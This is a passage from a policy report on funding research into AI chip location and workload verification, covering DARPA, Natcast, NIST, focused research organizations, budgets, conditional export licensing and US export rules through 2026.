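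The program sets 15 research challenges, five each on understanding how models reach their outputs, keeping them under human control, and protecting them from attack. None concerns where chips are, whether anyone has tampered with them, or how much computing they have done.

In the closest challenge, DARPA asks for an auditable record of an AI system from training to deployment. It suggests cryptographic signatures and reproducible training methods, both of which would be useful for workload verification. But DARPA wants the record so that an organization using a model can find out what went into it and what has changed. A method that works for that organization, which wants the record to be accurate, may fail against a developer hiding a training run from a treaty inspector.

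DARPA justifies the program by saying that companies neglect some problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This reasoning would apply equally well to chip verification, and IFP makes the same argument for public research on verification hardware.

DARPA plans to update the list of challenges every six months, so verification could still be added. DARPA, the NSF and their partners drew up the first list after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. A hardware challenge would also need help from the companies that design the chips, and a university team could do little without it.

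As of December 2026, neither DARPA nor IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, appeared to have announced a program dedicated to AI chip verification.

### What happened to Natcast

CNAS proposed the most specific task for Natcast, which was to announce a program on hardware-enabled mechanisms and invite proposals, as it had done for other kinds of chip research. The program could be a "grand challenge" to build secure mechanisms, including the protection they need against physical attack, or Natcast could run narrower programs on location verification and offline licensing.

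The NSTC had an advantage as a host, because the companies that would have to adopt a mechanism could take part in developing it. But its purpose was to strengthen the US chip industry, and verification was at most a side issue. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, written before Natcast closed, criticized the center as slow, cautious and too dependent on consensus among companies. It recommended that Natcast copy DARPA by hiring program managers from industry and universities for limited terms and giving them a research agenda independent of industry. Without such a change, chipmakers that disliked a verification feature might have delayed it.

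Natcast never got the chance to run such a program. CNAS published its paper in December 2024, a few weeks before President Trump took office. Former officials and board members told Zhang that the Commerce Department then withheld the approvals Natcast needed for its research agenda and new awards. Rebuilding.tech reported that NIST also dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw CHIPS Act research.

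On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ended the arrangement. In *Natcast CEO Letter*, Lutnick (2025) told Natcast's chief executive that the Biden administration had set up Natcast in violation of federal law. The department therefore refused to honor an agreement that promised Natcast up to $7.4 billion. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the department announced that it was taking the NSTC away from Natcast and later said that it would administer the research money itself.

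The legal argument rests on the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars officials from creating a corporation to act as a government agency unless a law specifically allows it. The Justice Department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan for Natcast complied, but in its 2025 opinion the department said the reasoning behind that advice was flawed. Lutnick also had political complaints. Zhang reports that he called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and objected that the agreement would bind future administrations to annual payments.

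The payments were partly intentional, because Natcast's creators wanted an independent body that could pursue long research projects without worrying about each year's federal budget. One former official told Zhang that the choice was between spending the money quickly, so that industry could take over, and building an institution to last for decades.

By November 2025 Natcast had laid off most of its staff. The department had also canceled three planned research facilities, including one in Arizona for packaging, the stage when manufacturers enclose chips and connect them to other parts. A packaging facility would have been a natural place to test tamper-responsive enclosures. Another former official estimated that NIST would need 200 to 300 people, many of them technical experts, to carry out Natcast's plans.

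These losses damage CNAS's plan, even though Commerce's decision did not close the Commons, which belongs to the Defense Department. A mechanism that did well there would no longer have Natcast to develop it further, and the disruption gives chipmakers a reason to be wary of the next consortium. One of Zhang's sources expected that many companies would not engage again after spending years working with Natcast.

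### Whether NIST would fund a verification project now

The Commerce Department replaced Natcast's separate programs with one open call for proposals, which NIST's CHIPS Research and Development Office issued in September 2025. In April 2026 the office amended the call to bring back the NSTC as part of it, along with an investment fund that buys stakes in companies. DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026) says the changes give the office more discretion over its priorities and put more emphasis on commercial products.

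A verification project could probably pass the first test, which is whether its subject is eligible. NIST's amended *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) includes "metrology for security and supply chain verification" among its topics. Metrology is the science of measurement, so a way of measuring whether someone has opened a chip's enclosure would seem to qualify. The call also invites proposals on provenance and security standards and on advanced packaging, but it does not mention export controls, chip location or on-chip governance.

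The rules on applicants would allow most of the proposed hosts. American companies, universities and nonprofits can apply, and foreign partners can join as subcontractors unless they come from a hostile country. The work can last about five years.

The $10 million minimum budget suits the larger proposals but excludes small ones. IAPS estimates that a software-only system for ping-based checks would cost far less than that, so an applicant would have to combine it with other work, such as better key protection and a program of attacks to test the result. The combination makes technical sense, but it would delay the ping-based system, which is the part closest to ready.

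NIST's selection criteria are a bigger obstacle. The agency judges each project's commercial viability, including evidence of demand and a suitable return on investment. It may also require recipients to give the government shares, royalties or licenses to their inventions. Zhang reports that NIST staff told applicants the agency would take an approach closer to venture capital, and strongly recommended that every proposal suggest a financial return for taxpayers.

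IFP argues for public money because it expects that the market will not build verification hardware in time. An applicant who makes that argument to NIST comes close to admitting that the project fails one of NIST's criteria. IFP also wants an open design that chipmakers can adopt freely, which leaves little for the government to collect royalties on.

An applicant could present the same technology as a way for AI companies to protect their models from theft. Demand for such protection already exists, and it overlaps heavily with what verification needs. The applicant could also argue from national security, since NIST gives the greatest weight to a proposal's contribution to economic and national security and to goals in published administration strategies. The AI Action Plan supports exploring location verification, so this argument would help a proposal on location verification more than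 one on workload verification.

Even a successful applicant would not be guaranteed funding for the whole project. NIST initially pays for only the first phase of a multi-phase project, and later payments depend on whether the work still fits NIST's priorities. Natcast's agreement was meant to avoid this uncertainty.

The office's awards so far show its preferences. In June 2026 it gave $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI to develop new materials, for work on chemicals, magnets and batteries, as Jamison (2026) reported in *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D*. In October it announced plans to support four companies working on chips and materials for electric power, including two developers of fusion energy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D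 Award with Atom Computing* (2026), from November, describes an award of up to $100 million to Atom Computing, which makes quantum computers.

One project comes closer to verification. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven companies. One of them, OBSIDIA Semiconductors, would receive up to $34 million to develop systems that identify counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them. The department still had to complete its checks and approve a final award.

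OBSIDIA's technology is meant to protect buyers from bad chips. It would not show BIS where a good chip went after the sale, but it could help a buyer confirm that a chip matches its published design. If inspectors could check a chip for hidden changes without taking it apart, a foreign government would have less reason to fear a secret kill switch. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the department had this use in mind.

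NIST paused applications on September 15, 2026 while it upgraded its systems. It expected to reopen the call in November, with a final deadline in September 2029. This leaves time for a verification proposal, though it would probably differ from most projects the office has funded.

### A DARPA-style program or a Focused Research Organization

IFP focuses on how the work should be run and leaves open who should run it. It argues against the usual way of funding science, in which an agency gives separate grants to many university labs, because progress would be slow and scattered and the results might have little to do with the chips AI companies use.

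There is a strong argument for developing the parts of a design like flexHEG together. The enclosure must fit around the guarantee processor, which depends on an interlock that controls the AI chip's data path. A lab that develops one of these parts alone may choose a size, power level or connection that makes the others impossible. Grants make more sense for narrower questions, such as whether a particular sensor can detect drilling.

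IFP suggests two alternatives. One is a DARPA-style program, in which the government would pay several competing teams to try different approaches at once. The other is a Focused Research Organization (FRO), a nonprofit that one team runs much like a startup to solve a single technical problem within a fixed time. Governments, private donors or both can fund an FRO.

IFP considers scale the main advantage of the DARPA model, because several teams can test different ideas. An FRO gives up this variety for speed and focus, since everyone works on the same design. IFP does not choose between the two, but in either case it wants chip designers, AI developers and large data center companies involved from the start, so that the finished design fits equipment they already use.

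The choice depends on which part of the work is most uncertain. Nobody yet knows which kind of enclosure can keep out a well-funded attacker, and several competing teams would be more likely to find out than a single team committed to its first idea. Putting the parts together, however, requires constant cooperation among people working on the same machine. A sensible program might therefore begin with competing teams on tamper protection and form a focused research organization (FRO) once one approach had survived serious attacks. This approach would take longer than starting an FRO immediately, which matters if the aim is to get the technology into data centers that companies are building now.

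Natcast's closure raises a legal issue that IFP's essay does not discuss. An FRO that federal officials set up without a law authorizing it could face the objection that the Justice Department raised against Natcast. An FRO that private founders create, and that then applies for federal money like anyone else, would probably avoid the problem. It could also keep working on donations if a new administration lost interest. A program inside DARPA needs no new corporation.

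An FRO may also be easier for foreign governments to trust, especially if its money comes from several countries or from private donors. An open design would help a DARPA program earn their trust too, but they may still be suspicious of who chose the design and why.

### Allies and rivals as partners

CNAS saw two reasons to involve other governments, and they point to different countries.

For export controls, the important countries are those that help make the most advanced chips. CNAS named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and recommended that the State and Commerce departments raise on-chip governance in talks with them. Because so few countries help make these chips, an agreement among them could ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip had on-chip governance mechanisms. It would also protect American chipmakers, which might otherwise lose customers to foreign competitors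 selling chips without the mechanisms.

For international rules on AI, such as an agreement to report large training runs, CNAS looked first to Britain and the European Union. It thought reliable on-chip verification might allow faster and more flexible arrangements than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

These recommendations ask the US government to pursue diplomacy. CNAS's suggestion about ARIA comes closest to an allied research program. ARIA could fund work on the mechanisms and look for vulnerabilities in current and future chips. This division of labor has some appeal because British researchers have no stake in sales of American chips, and a second government's tests would be more convincing to foreign buyers. But ARIA has no power over what Nvidia or AMD put in their chips, so its results would matter only if American officials or the companies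 acted on them.

As of December 2026, neither ARIA nor other allied research agencies appeared to have announced a program dedicated to verifying AI chips.

A more ambitious call for international work came from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, who published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond what people can understand or control. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress.

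The letter does not mention chips or verification, and it names no agency to lead the work. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and noted that the administration had spent the previous two months restricting the release of some advanced models. The vague request was easier for many people to sign, but it gives officials no particular program to start.

Verification research still fits the request. Companies and countries that agreed to slow down would need workload verification to check on one another, and location checks would help little. The letter therefore supports a broad research program more than a narrow one.

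Some supporters of the letter came closer to saying this. The blogger Zvi collected their remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted governments to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination," and thought the work urgent even if nobody ever had to use that capacity. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other AI companies and open-source developers. Anthropic also endorsed the letter. In these remarks, none of them asked for hardware research in particular.

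The critics Zvi quotes or describes were mostly arguing about something else. Some saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step toward tyranny. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. He doubted that security measures and oversight would help once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. His objection bears on verification only indirectly, because proof that a rival is not training a dangerous model helps much more with preventing such a system than with controlling one that already exists.

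Another signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, pointed out that companies coordinating a slowdown would run into antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. This is a reason to involve a government even if the companies pay for the research and do most of it.

Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, argued that an agreement could start with just the United States and China. Such an agreement would make it harder to choose a host, because Chinese officials would be unlikely to rely on a guarantee processor designed by DARPA, and American officials would be unlikely to rely on one from a Chinese laboratory. Each side could design its own and let the other inspect it, or both could pay a neutral organization to develop one they could check together. The second option might look like an FRO sponsored by two rival governments, which has no obvious precedent in AI.

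## Setting the budget, the schedule and the tests of success

IFP gives the firmest budget for a public program on AI chip verification, about $30 million over three years. Most other proposals call for research money without giving an amount. Private donors name smaller sums and have already committed several million dollars to the same technology.

### The sums that proposals name

IFP believes a well-run program could build a prototype of its full design for $30 million, but it gives no breakdown of that figure.

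Neither of CNAS's 2024 papers sets a program budget. In the January paper, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could make on-chip mechanisms secure enough in 18 months to four years. The December paper only repeats IAPS's estimate for ping-based location checks.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification project inside one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, possibly Sandia, and a defense contract for Nvidia to speed up the hardware work. It does not estimate the cost of either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists research funding among its open challenges and suggests AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA as sources, but it does not give an amount either.

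Private funding started in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, would provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the donor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. About three-quarters of the total was for the companies Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec, and most of the rest was for university teams.

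Longview Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break all three. It also considered a seed grant in the same range for a Focused Research Organization that would build flexHEGs.

| Source | Sum | Schedule | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | About $30 million | 3 years | Complete prototype at TRL 5 to 6 |
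| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4.1 million | Prototypes within 12 months | Separate flexHEG components at TRL 6 to 7 |
| Longview Philanthropy, open call | $2 million to $10 million | Usable within 1 to 5 years | Several kinds of mechanism |
| Longview Philanthropy, seed grant | $2 million to $10 million | 2 to 3 years | Working flexHEGs |
| CNAS, January 2024 | None | 18 months to 4 years | Adequate hardware security |
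| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | None | About 18 months | Compelling flexHEG prototypes |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped to reach a higher readiness level than IFP, in a third of the time and for about a seventh of the money. The two goals are closer than they look because the fund was paying for parts, such as an enclosure or a way to detect tampering, and a part can work well alone long before it is combined with the others. Longview's seed grant was only meant to get an organization started.

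A public program should begin by finding out what these grants produced. If one of the companies already has an enclosure that survives a serious attack, the government can skip a year of work. If none does, $30 million may be too little.

### What $30 million would buy

IFP's budget averages $10 million a year. If an experienced hardware engineer costs $350,000 a year with overheads, twenty of them would cost $7 million, leaving $3 million for equipment, chips and outside attackers. The annual budget is therefore enough for one strong team or several small ones, but probably not for several strong teams that each build the whole system, as a DARPA-style competition would ideally have.

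IFP's budget would not come close to paying for a new AI chip. *Design Conductor* (2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, and the time at 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. That cost estimate may be high, since the paper presents an AI agent as another way to design processors, but even a much lower figure would exceed IFP's budget. A single *tape-out*, the step of sending a finished design to the factory, can cost tens of millions of dollars. One tape-out on a leading-edge process could use up all three years of funding and leave no money to fix a mistake.

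The prototype would therefore have to use existing AI chips. Engineers could build the guarantee processor on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture, and fit an enclosure around a standard Nvidia board. Longview also gives priority to mechanisms that companies can add to current chips through a firmware update or a retrofit.

The interlock is harder to retrofit because it has to control the data going into and out of the AI chip. Baker and colleagues describe a substitute device that intercepts the data passing between chips and checks whether it matches what the owner claims to be running. They think that some versions could be added to existing equipment but that the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip. A $30 million program could thus plausibly show that the enclosure and the guarantee processor work while leaving the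 interlock in a weaker form, and finishing the interlock would depend on a chip designer.

The budget would also cover only part of what an international agreement needs. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
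- national intelligence

For the first three, they list 11 research and infrastructure challenges, including a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design. Splitting $30 million equally would give each challenge about $2.7 million. IFP's program would leave most of the challenges to others. Whistleblower programs need little or no new technology, so a government that wanted some assurance soon could start with them for much less.

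$30 million is a modest sum for the organizations involved. Congress allocated $11 billion to research and development under the CHIPS Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the program would take less than 0.3 percent of that. The Commerce Department has offered up to $34 million to OBSIDIA alone for inspecting components. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and $30 million is about 0.03 percent of that.

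BIS is the exception, because a program costing $10 million a year would equal about 5 percent of the total budget that CNAS reported for the bureau in 2025 and 18 percent of its enforcement budget. BIS could not fund the program without cutting investigations, which is a good reason to have another agency pay.

### How long the work would take

Extra money can speed up some of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to "trade money for speed", with bonuses for teams that finished by agreed dates. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some mechanisms need *serial time*, because their steps have to happen in order however many people are available. For example, a team has to build an enclosure before attackers can test it, then fix the flaws they find.

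Three years is a normal length for a government program of this kind. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), a solicitation for research on cybersecurity, AI models and AI hardware, sets out two 18-month phases after a three-month period for security arrangements. Bidders must also estimate the cost of a further 12-month phase to help put the results into use, if needed. The unclassified text gives no total budget.

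It is also a poor guide because DARPA classifies the technical content as top secret and excludes foreign organizations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it concerns verification. IFP, by contrast, wants a program that works in the open.

### Advance market commitments

Two other proposals would have companies pay for most of the research. One is the *advance market commitment*, a type of contract used for vaccines that CNAS adapted for chips. In its usual form, the government publishes a specification and a price, companies develop the product at their own expense, and the government pays only for products that meet the specification.

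For example, suppose the government promised an extra $1,000 for each of the first 50,000 AI chips sold in an enclosure that met its standard. The offer would cost $50 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Nvidia earns that much in about an hour, so it would have little reason to delay a new chip for the money. But the offer could matter a lot to a small company that makes enclosures for other companies' chips, such as TamperSec, whose recommended grant in the 2024 round was $461,000.

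CNAS's version offers access to foreign customers instead of a purchase. That access is worth far more to a big chip designer, but a government can withdraw it more easily.

Either kind of promise depends on a specification written years ahead. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, but security has no equivalent test, because a product that passes has only withstood the people who attacked it. If the standard is too loose, the government pays for a product that smugglers soon learn to defeat, and if it is too strict, companies may not try to meet it. The government could hold back part of the payment until the product has survived, say, two years of public attacks, though small companies would find the wait hard to finance.

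### Conditional export licensing

Conditional export licensing makes it easier to sell chips abroad if they have approved security features. For example, CNAS proposed in December 2024 to favor chips with location verification in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The most detailed version is Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Burga, a fellow at IFP, also co-wrote the CNAS paper, so the two proposals are not independent.

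Burga's plan would amend a *license exception*, a category of sales that need no license. At the time, the exception let companies in many partly restricted countries each receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million. A smuggler could set up several shell companies and use the allowance for each. Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips, worth about $5 million, for companies in less trusted destinations, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. The old limit would still apply to chips that BIS had certified as "High Security".

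To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of two features. The first, which would count from 60 days after the rule, would let BIS and the exporter check regularly that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The second, which would count after 10 months, would make the chip much less useful for prohibited work, for example by slowing it down if it lacks a valid license. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and be costly to defeat. One certificate would cover every chip of the same model. Exporters would have to report any successful attack, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

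The plan puts the burden of proof on the chip companies. They could meet it by hiring independent evaluators, offering rewards for finding flaws, or showing that they would notice if someone defeated the protection. BIS would judge the evidence with help from the Defense Department and NIST. Burga chose this because BIS is short of money and staff and may not be able to write precise specifications for technology that doesn't exist yet.

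The best feature of Burga's proposal is that it tightens controls on less secure chips and keeps the existing limit for certified ones, so smugglers would be no better off than before if a certified mechanism proved worthless. Burga would not use certificates to open sales to China, because a government with enough resources might defeat any mechanism. CNAS's January 2024 plan was bolder on this point.

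The 60-day date looks optimistic. Pings already work on current chips, but those chips are vulnerable to physical attack, so BIS would have to accept fairly weak protection at first or certify nothing. Burga responds that a smuggler might have to extract a key from each chip separately and then fake the timing of thousands of replies, which would be slow and expensive. That difficulty is a reasonable basis for a first certificate, as long as nobody finds a way to extract the keys in bulk.

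Burga also says the plan needs no additional government spending. That is true of the research, but BIS would still need people who can tell when an attack report makes a product look more secure than it is. Companies would pay the evaluators whose reports their sales depend on, and evaluators who fail products may not be hired again. A small public budget for independent tests would make the certificates much more credible.

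The precedent Burga cites shows the incentive can work. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the major American cloud providers now advertise that they comply. But those companies adopted a mature technology with established tests. Some of the tamper protection for AI chips still has to be invented, and a company deciding whether to pay for that work has to guess what the export rules will be when it finishes.

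Those rules have changed quickly. The license exception belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists that rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. A company that had started work on a certificate would have lost its reward within months. The November 2026 rule has since imposed license requirements on four of the countries on Burga's list, and BIS could attach a similar condition to that rule's exceptions.

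The government also relaxes controls for other reasons, which makes the reward less valuable. On January 13, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review applications case by case, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A chipmaker that expects to negotiate access has less reason to seek it by developing better verification. Case-by-case review, however, lets BIS favor chips with better verification.

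Foreign buyers might also reject the features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, citing claims by American experts that such chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room competitors elsewhere have. A feature that helps a chip get an American license could therefore drive the buyer away. Location checks that reveal only a rough area are less likely to put buyers off than a mechanism that can slow a chip down.

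### A sample charter

The charter below is illustrative, and no agency has proposed it. It fits IFP's proposed budget of $30 million and schedule of three years. Teams would compete before the program chose one design. The thresholds are examples, and a real program would need to set its own with engineers.

| Year and budget | Milestone | Test that shows it was met | Grounds for stopping early |
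|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, $8 million | Three teams each build an enclosure for an existing AI chip; a fourth builds a ping system | Attackers fail to open any of 30 units of at least one design without leaving evidence; pings place every test chip within 500 km despite attempts to cheat | Attackers defeat all three designs for less than $25,000 per chip, and no team has a credible repair |
| Year 2, $12 million | One team joins the best enclosure to a guarantee processor | Auditors use the processor's signed records to find 5 falsely described jobs among 20 | The AI chip can exchange data without the processor detecting it, or loses more than 10 percent of its speed |
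| Year 3, $10 million | Sealed chips do ordinary work for 90 days in a commercial data center | The operator reports on speed, repairs and false alarms; new attackers repeat the first year's tests | No chip designer or large buyer will commit its own engineers to the next stage |

The location threshold comes from Longview, which wanted a prototype accurate to between about 100 and 500 km and suggested cutting the delay to under 5 milliseconds. These targets are consistent, since a 5-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 500 km from the server. Accuracy to 100 km would require a reply within 1 millisecond.

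The number of enclosures comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. So if attackers leave evidence on all 30 units, their chance of escaping notice on any one unit is probably below 10 percent. That would be enough to deter most smugglers, who have to tamper with hundreds of chips without being caught once.

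The trials are not fully independent, however, because attackers learn. Someone who finds a clean way in on the twentieth unit can use it on every later one. The program should therefore let the same attackers keep trying and give the most weight to their last attempts. The $25,000 threshold is roughly the price of an H100 in Burga's figures, so if defeating the protection cost that much per chip, it would about double what a smuggler pays for the hardware.

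In the second year, the auditors would know that five of the 20 job descriptions were false but not which ones. Their chance of guessing the right five would be about 1 in 15,500, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the records are useful. It would not show that the records could expose a developer who had years to prepare a deception, so the people writing the false descriptions should have time and money to make them convincing.

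The third year's test would provide much less evidence about reliability. An enclosure that destroys a chip by mistake costs an honest customer $25,000, and a company with 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 of them a year if the error rate were 1 percent. If the trial ran 72 chips for 90 days, or about 18 years of operation in total, and none failed, the error rate could still be as high as 17 percent a year by the same rule. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take about 1,200 chips, which would cost $30 million, the whole budget. The program would have to borrow chips from a data center company or leave this question to industry.

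The Survival and Flourishing Fund's terms would suit the contracts. The fund required applicants to state delivery dates and clear conditions for success, and to publish their designs by default. It allowed exceptions for parts that depend on secrecy, such as some seals that reveal tampering.

If the program aimed at an agreement between rival governments, foreign engineers could join the third year's attacks. Each government would have more reason to trust an enclosure that its own specialists had failed to open. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a precedent, the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods for monitoring each other's underground nuclear explosions.

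IFP does not specify what the handover to industry would cost. The charter could copy DARPA and have the winning team estimate the cost of a fourth year before the third begins. Chip designers and data center companies would then know what they are being asked to take on while they can still influence the design.

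## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked agencies to do

A program like the one in the sample charter needs an agency with the authority and money to start it. The Trump administration has come closest to assigning the work in one sentence of its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025. That sentence covers only location verification and provides no money.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting of the plan and oversees its implementation, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan is a policy statement and cannot spend money or change an export rule by itself. Its tasks are listed under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions." On the day the plan was released, President Trump signed three executive orders, on data center permits, government purchases of AI and AI exports, but none on location verification.

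### The sentence on location verification

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) asks the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council (NSC) to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". The request is in the plan's section on export enforcement, and its goal is to ensure that chips are not in "countries of concern."

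That goal suits ping-based checks. "Existing" features would include the signing keys in current chips, and "new" allows for research. The White House set no budget or deadline and did not ask for a report, prototype or test. It also put three offices in charge, so no single official is accountable for the result.

"Explore" is a weak verb. The White House also used it in the plan for a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, which it had not committed to. In the next item on export enforcement, it used firmer language, telling the Commerce Department to "establish a new effort" with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls around the world. They would monitor new AI computing technology, work out where chips might be diverted, and increase inspections in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer.

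The law firm Crowell & Moring overstated the sentence on location in *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that the plan tasks Commerce with identifying features "to impose" on AI chips. The plan asks officials only to explore such features, which they could then reject. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quoted the sentence without adding to it.

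### How the White House ordered research on AI models

Another part of the plan, on making AI systems easier to understand and control, does order research. In the archived text of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the first task is to "launch a technology development program", which DARPA would lead with help from the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House explained that nobody can fully predict how today's AI models will behave, which makes them hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

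The White House also asked for this research to be a priority in the next national AI research and development strategy, which guides federal spending. It made no similar request for verification hardware.

Neither instruction includes a budget or a deadline, so money does not explain the difference between them. The instruction on AI models has one lead agency, DARPA, which already runs research programs, and outsiders can see whether it launches the program. In June 2026, eleven months after the plan came out, DARPA (2026) published its report on AI Forge, the AI security program described earlier, and cited the White House's instruction in a footnote.

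The plan's wording may not have been decisive. DARPA had its own reasons to study the reliability of AI models, and AI companies were willing to help. BIS has little experience funding research, and firmer wording would not have changed that. Still, the White House could easily have written a similar instruction on verification, such as asking DARPA to launch a program on tamper-resistant AI chips with NIST and BIS.

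### Which requests the White House took up

Think tanks have asked the government for much more than location verification. The table compares their main requests with the plan.

| Request | Source | What the White House included |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification for AI chips | CNAS, IAPS | Yes, as something to explore |
| An interagency group led by NIST | CNAS | Partly: three lead offices, but not NIST |
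| DARPA research on chip mechanisms | CNAS | No, only research on AI models |
| A prototype that can prove how chips are used | IFP | No |
| Focused Research Organizations | IFP | Yes, but for scientific discovery |
| Easier exports for chips with security features | CNAS, Burga | No |
| Prizes for finding flaws in AI chips | CNAS | No, only a hackathon to test AI systems |
| Talks with allies about on-chip governance | CNAS | Partly: talks about matching US export controls |
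| A larger budget for BIS | CNAS | No, only more monitoring abroad |

The chip proposals the White House adopted all serve export enforcement. IAPS had argued that location verification would help enforce existing controls and make new kinds of regulation possible, but the White House accepted only the first argument and left out workload verification. This fits the administration's earlier decision to revoke President Biden's order on AI.

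Two other parts of the plan could support verification research indirectly. One recommends long-term agreements with Focused Research Organizations that use AI and other new technologies to make scientific advances. A team building a flexHEG prototype could try to qualify, although it would be engineering a way to monitor AI chips rather than using them for science.

The other calls for the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, NSC and NIST to write technical standards for high-security data centers, which would have to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The standards might include tamper protection for chips. But the government would trust the data center's owner, as in Breckenfeld's 2020 plan, so the standards might not protect a chip from its owner.

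The White House also told Commerce to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, including chips, if the deals met US-approved security requirements. Location verification would have been an obvious requirement to include, but the plan does not specify what the requirements should be, so Commerce could still add it.

### The earlier rule that required proof

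Six months before the plan, BIS had gone further than the plan's request to "explore." In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published on January 13, the bureau announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. One kind of authorization under the rule required proof that chips had not moved. This would have given buyers a commercial reason to develop reliable evidence of location, much as Burga's conditional licensing plan intended.

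The rule also changed the Data Center Validated End User program, which approved data center operators in advance so that exporters did not need a separate license for each sale to them. A location condition would fit naturally into advance approval, because BIS already knows the operator and can withdraw the approval if chips go missing.

Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. BIS (2025) gave them 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to meet most of the requirements, and a year to meet those in a few paragraphs of the rule. Just before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The bureau also promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes. The government therefore did not learn whether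 data center operators could prove where their chips were, or whether smugglers could fake the proof.

Morrison Foerster links the withdrawal to protests from industry and US allies about the effects of the whole rule, and the White House endorsed exploring location verification only two months later, so the withdrawal does not show that the administration opposed location checks. It did remove a ready-made way to require them.

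BIS took another 18 months to formally remove the rule. Its November 2026 rule on remote access did so and also abolished the Data Center Validated End User program, according to Holland & Knight.

### What the Commerce Department did after July 2025

After the plan came out, BIS made several major decisions about AI chip exports. In each, it could have required location verification or rewarded companies for using it, but its main published rules relied on other kinds of evidence.

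The first was BIS's January 2026 change to its policy on exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and every shipment must meet another condition before it leaves the United States.

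Location verification would have added little to this policy, because these chips go to China legally and the open question is who uses them there.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In response, Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises exporters to investigate who owns their buyers, screen customers and keep records for at least five years. These precautions help against a Chinese subsidiary that does not hide its owner, but they would do much less against a shell company like the one in the Malaysian case.

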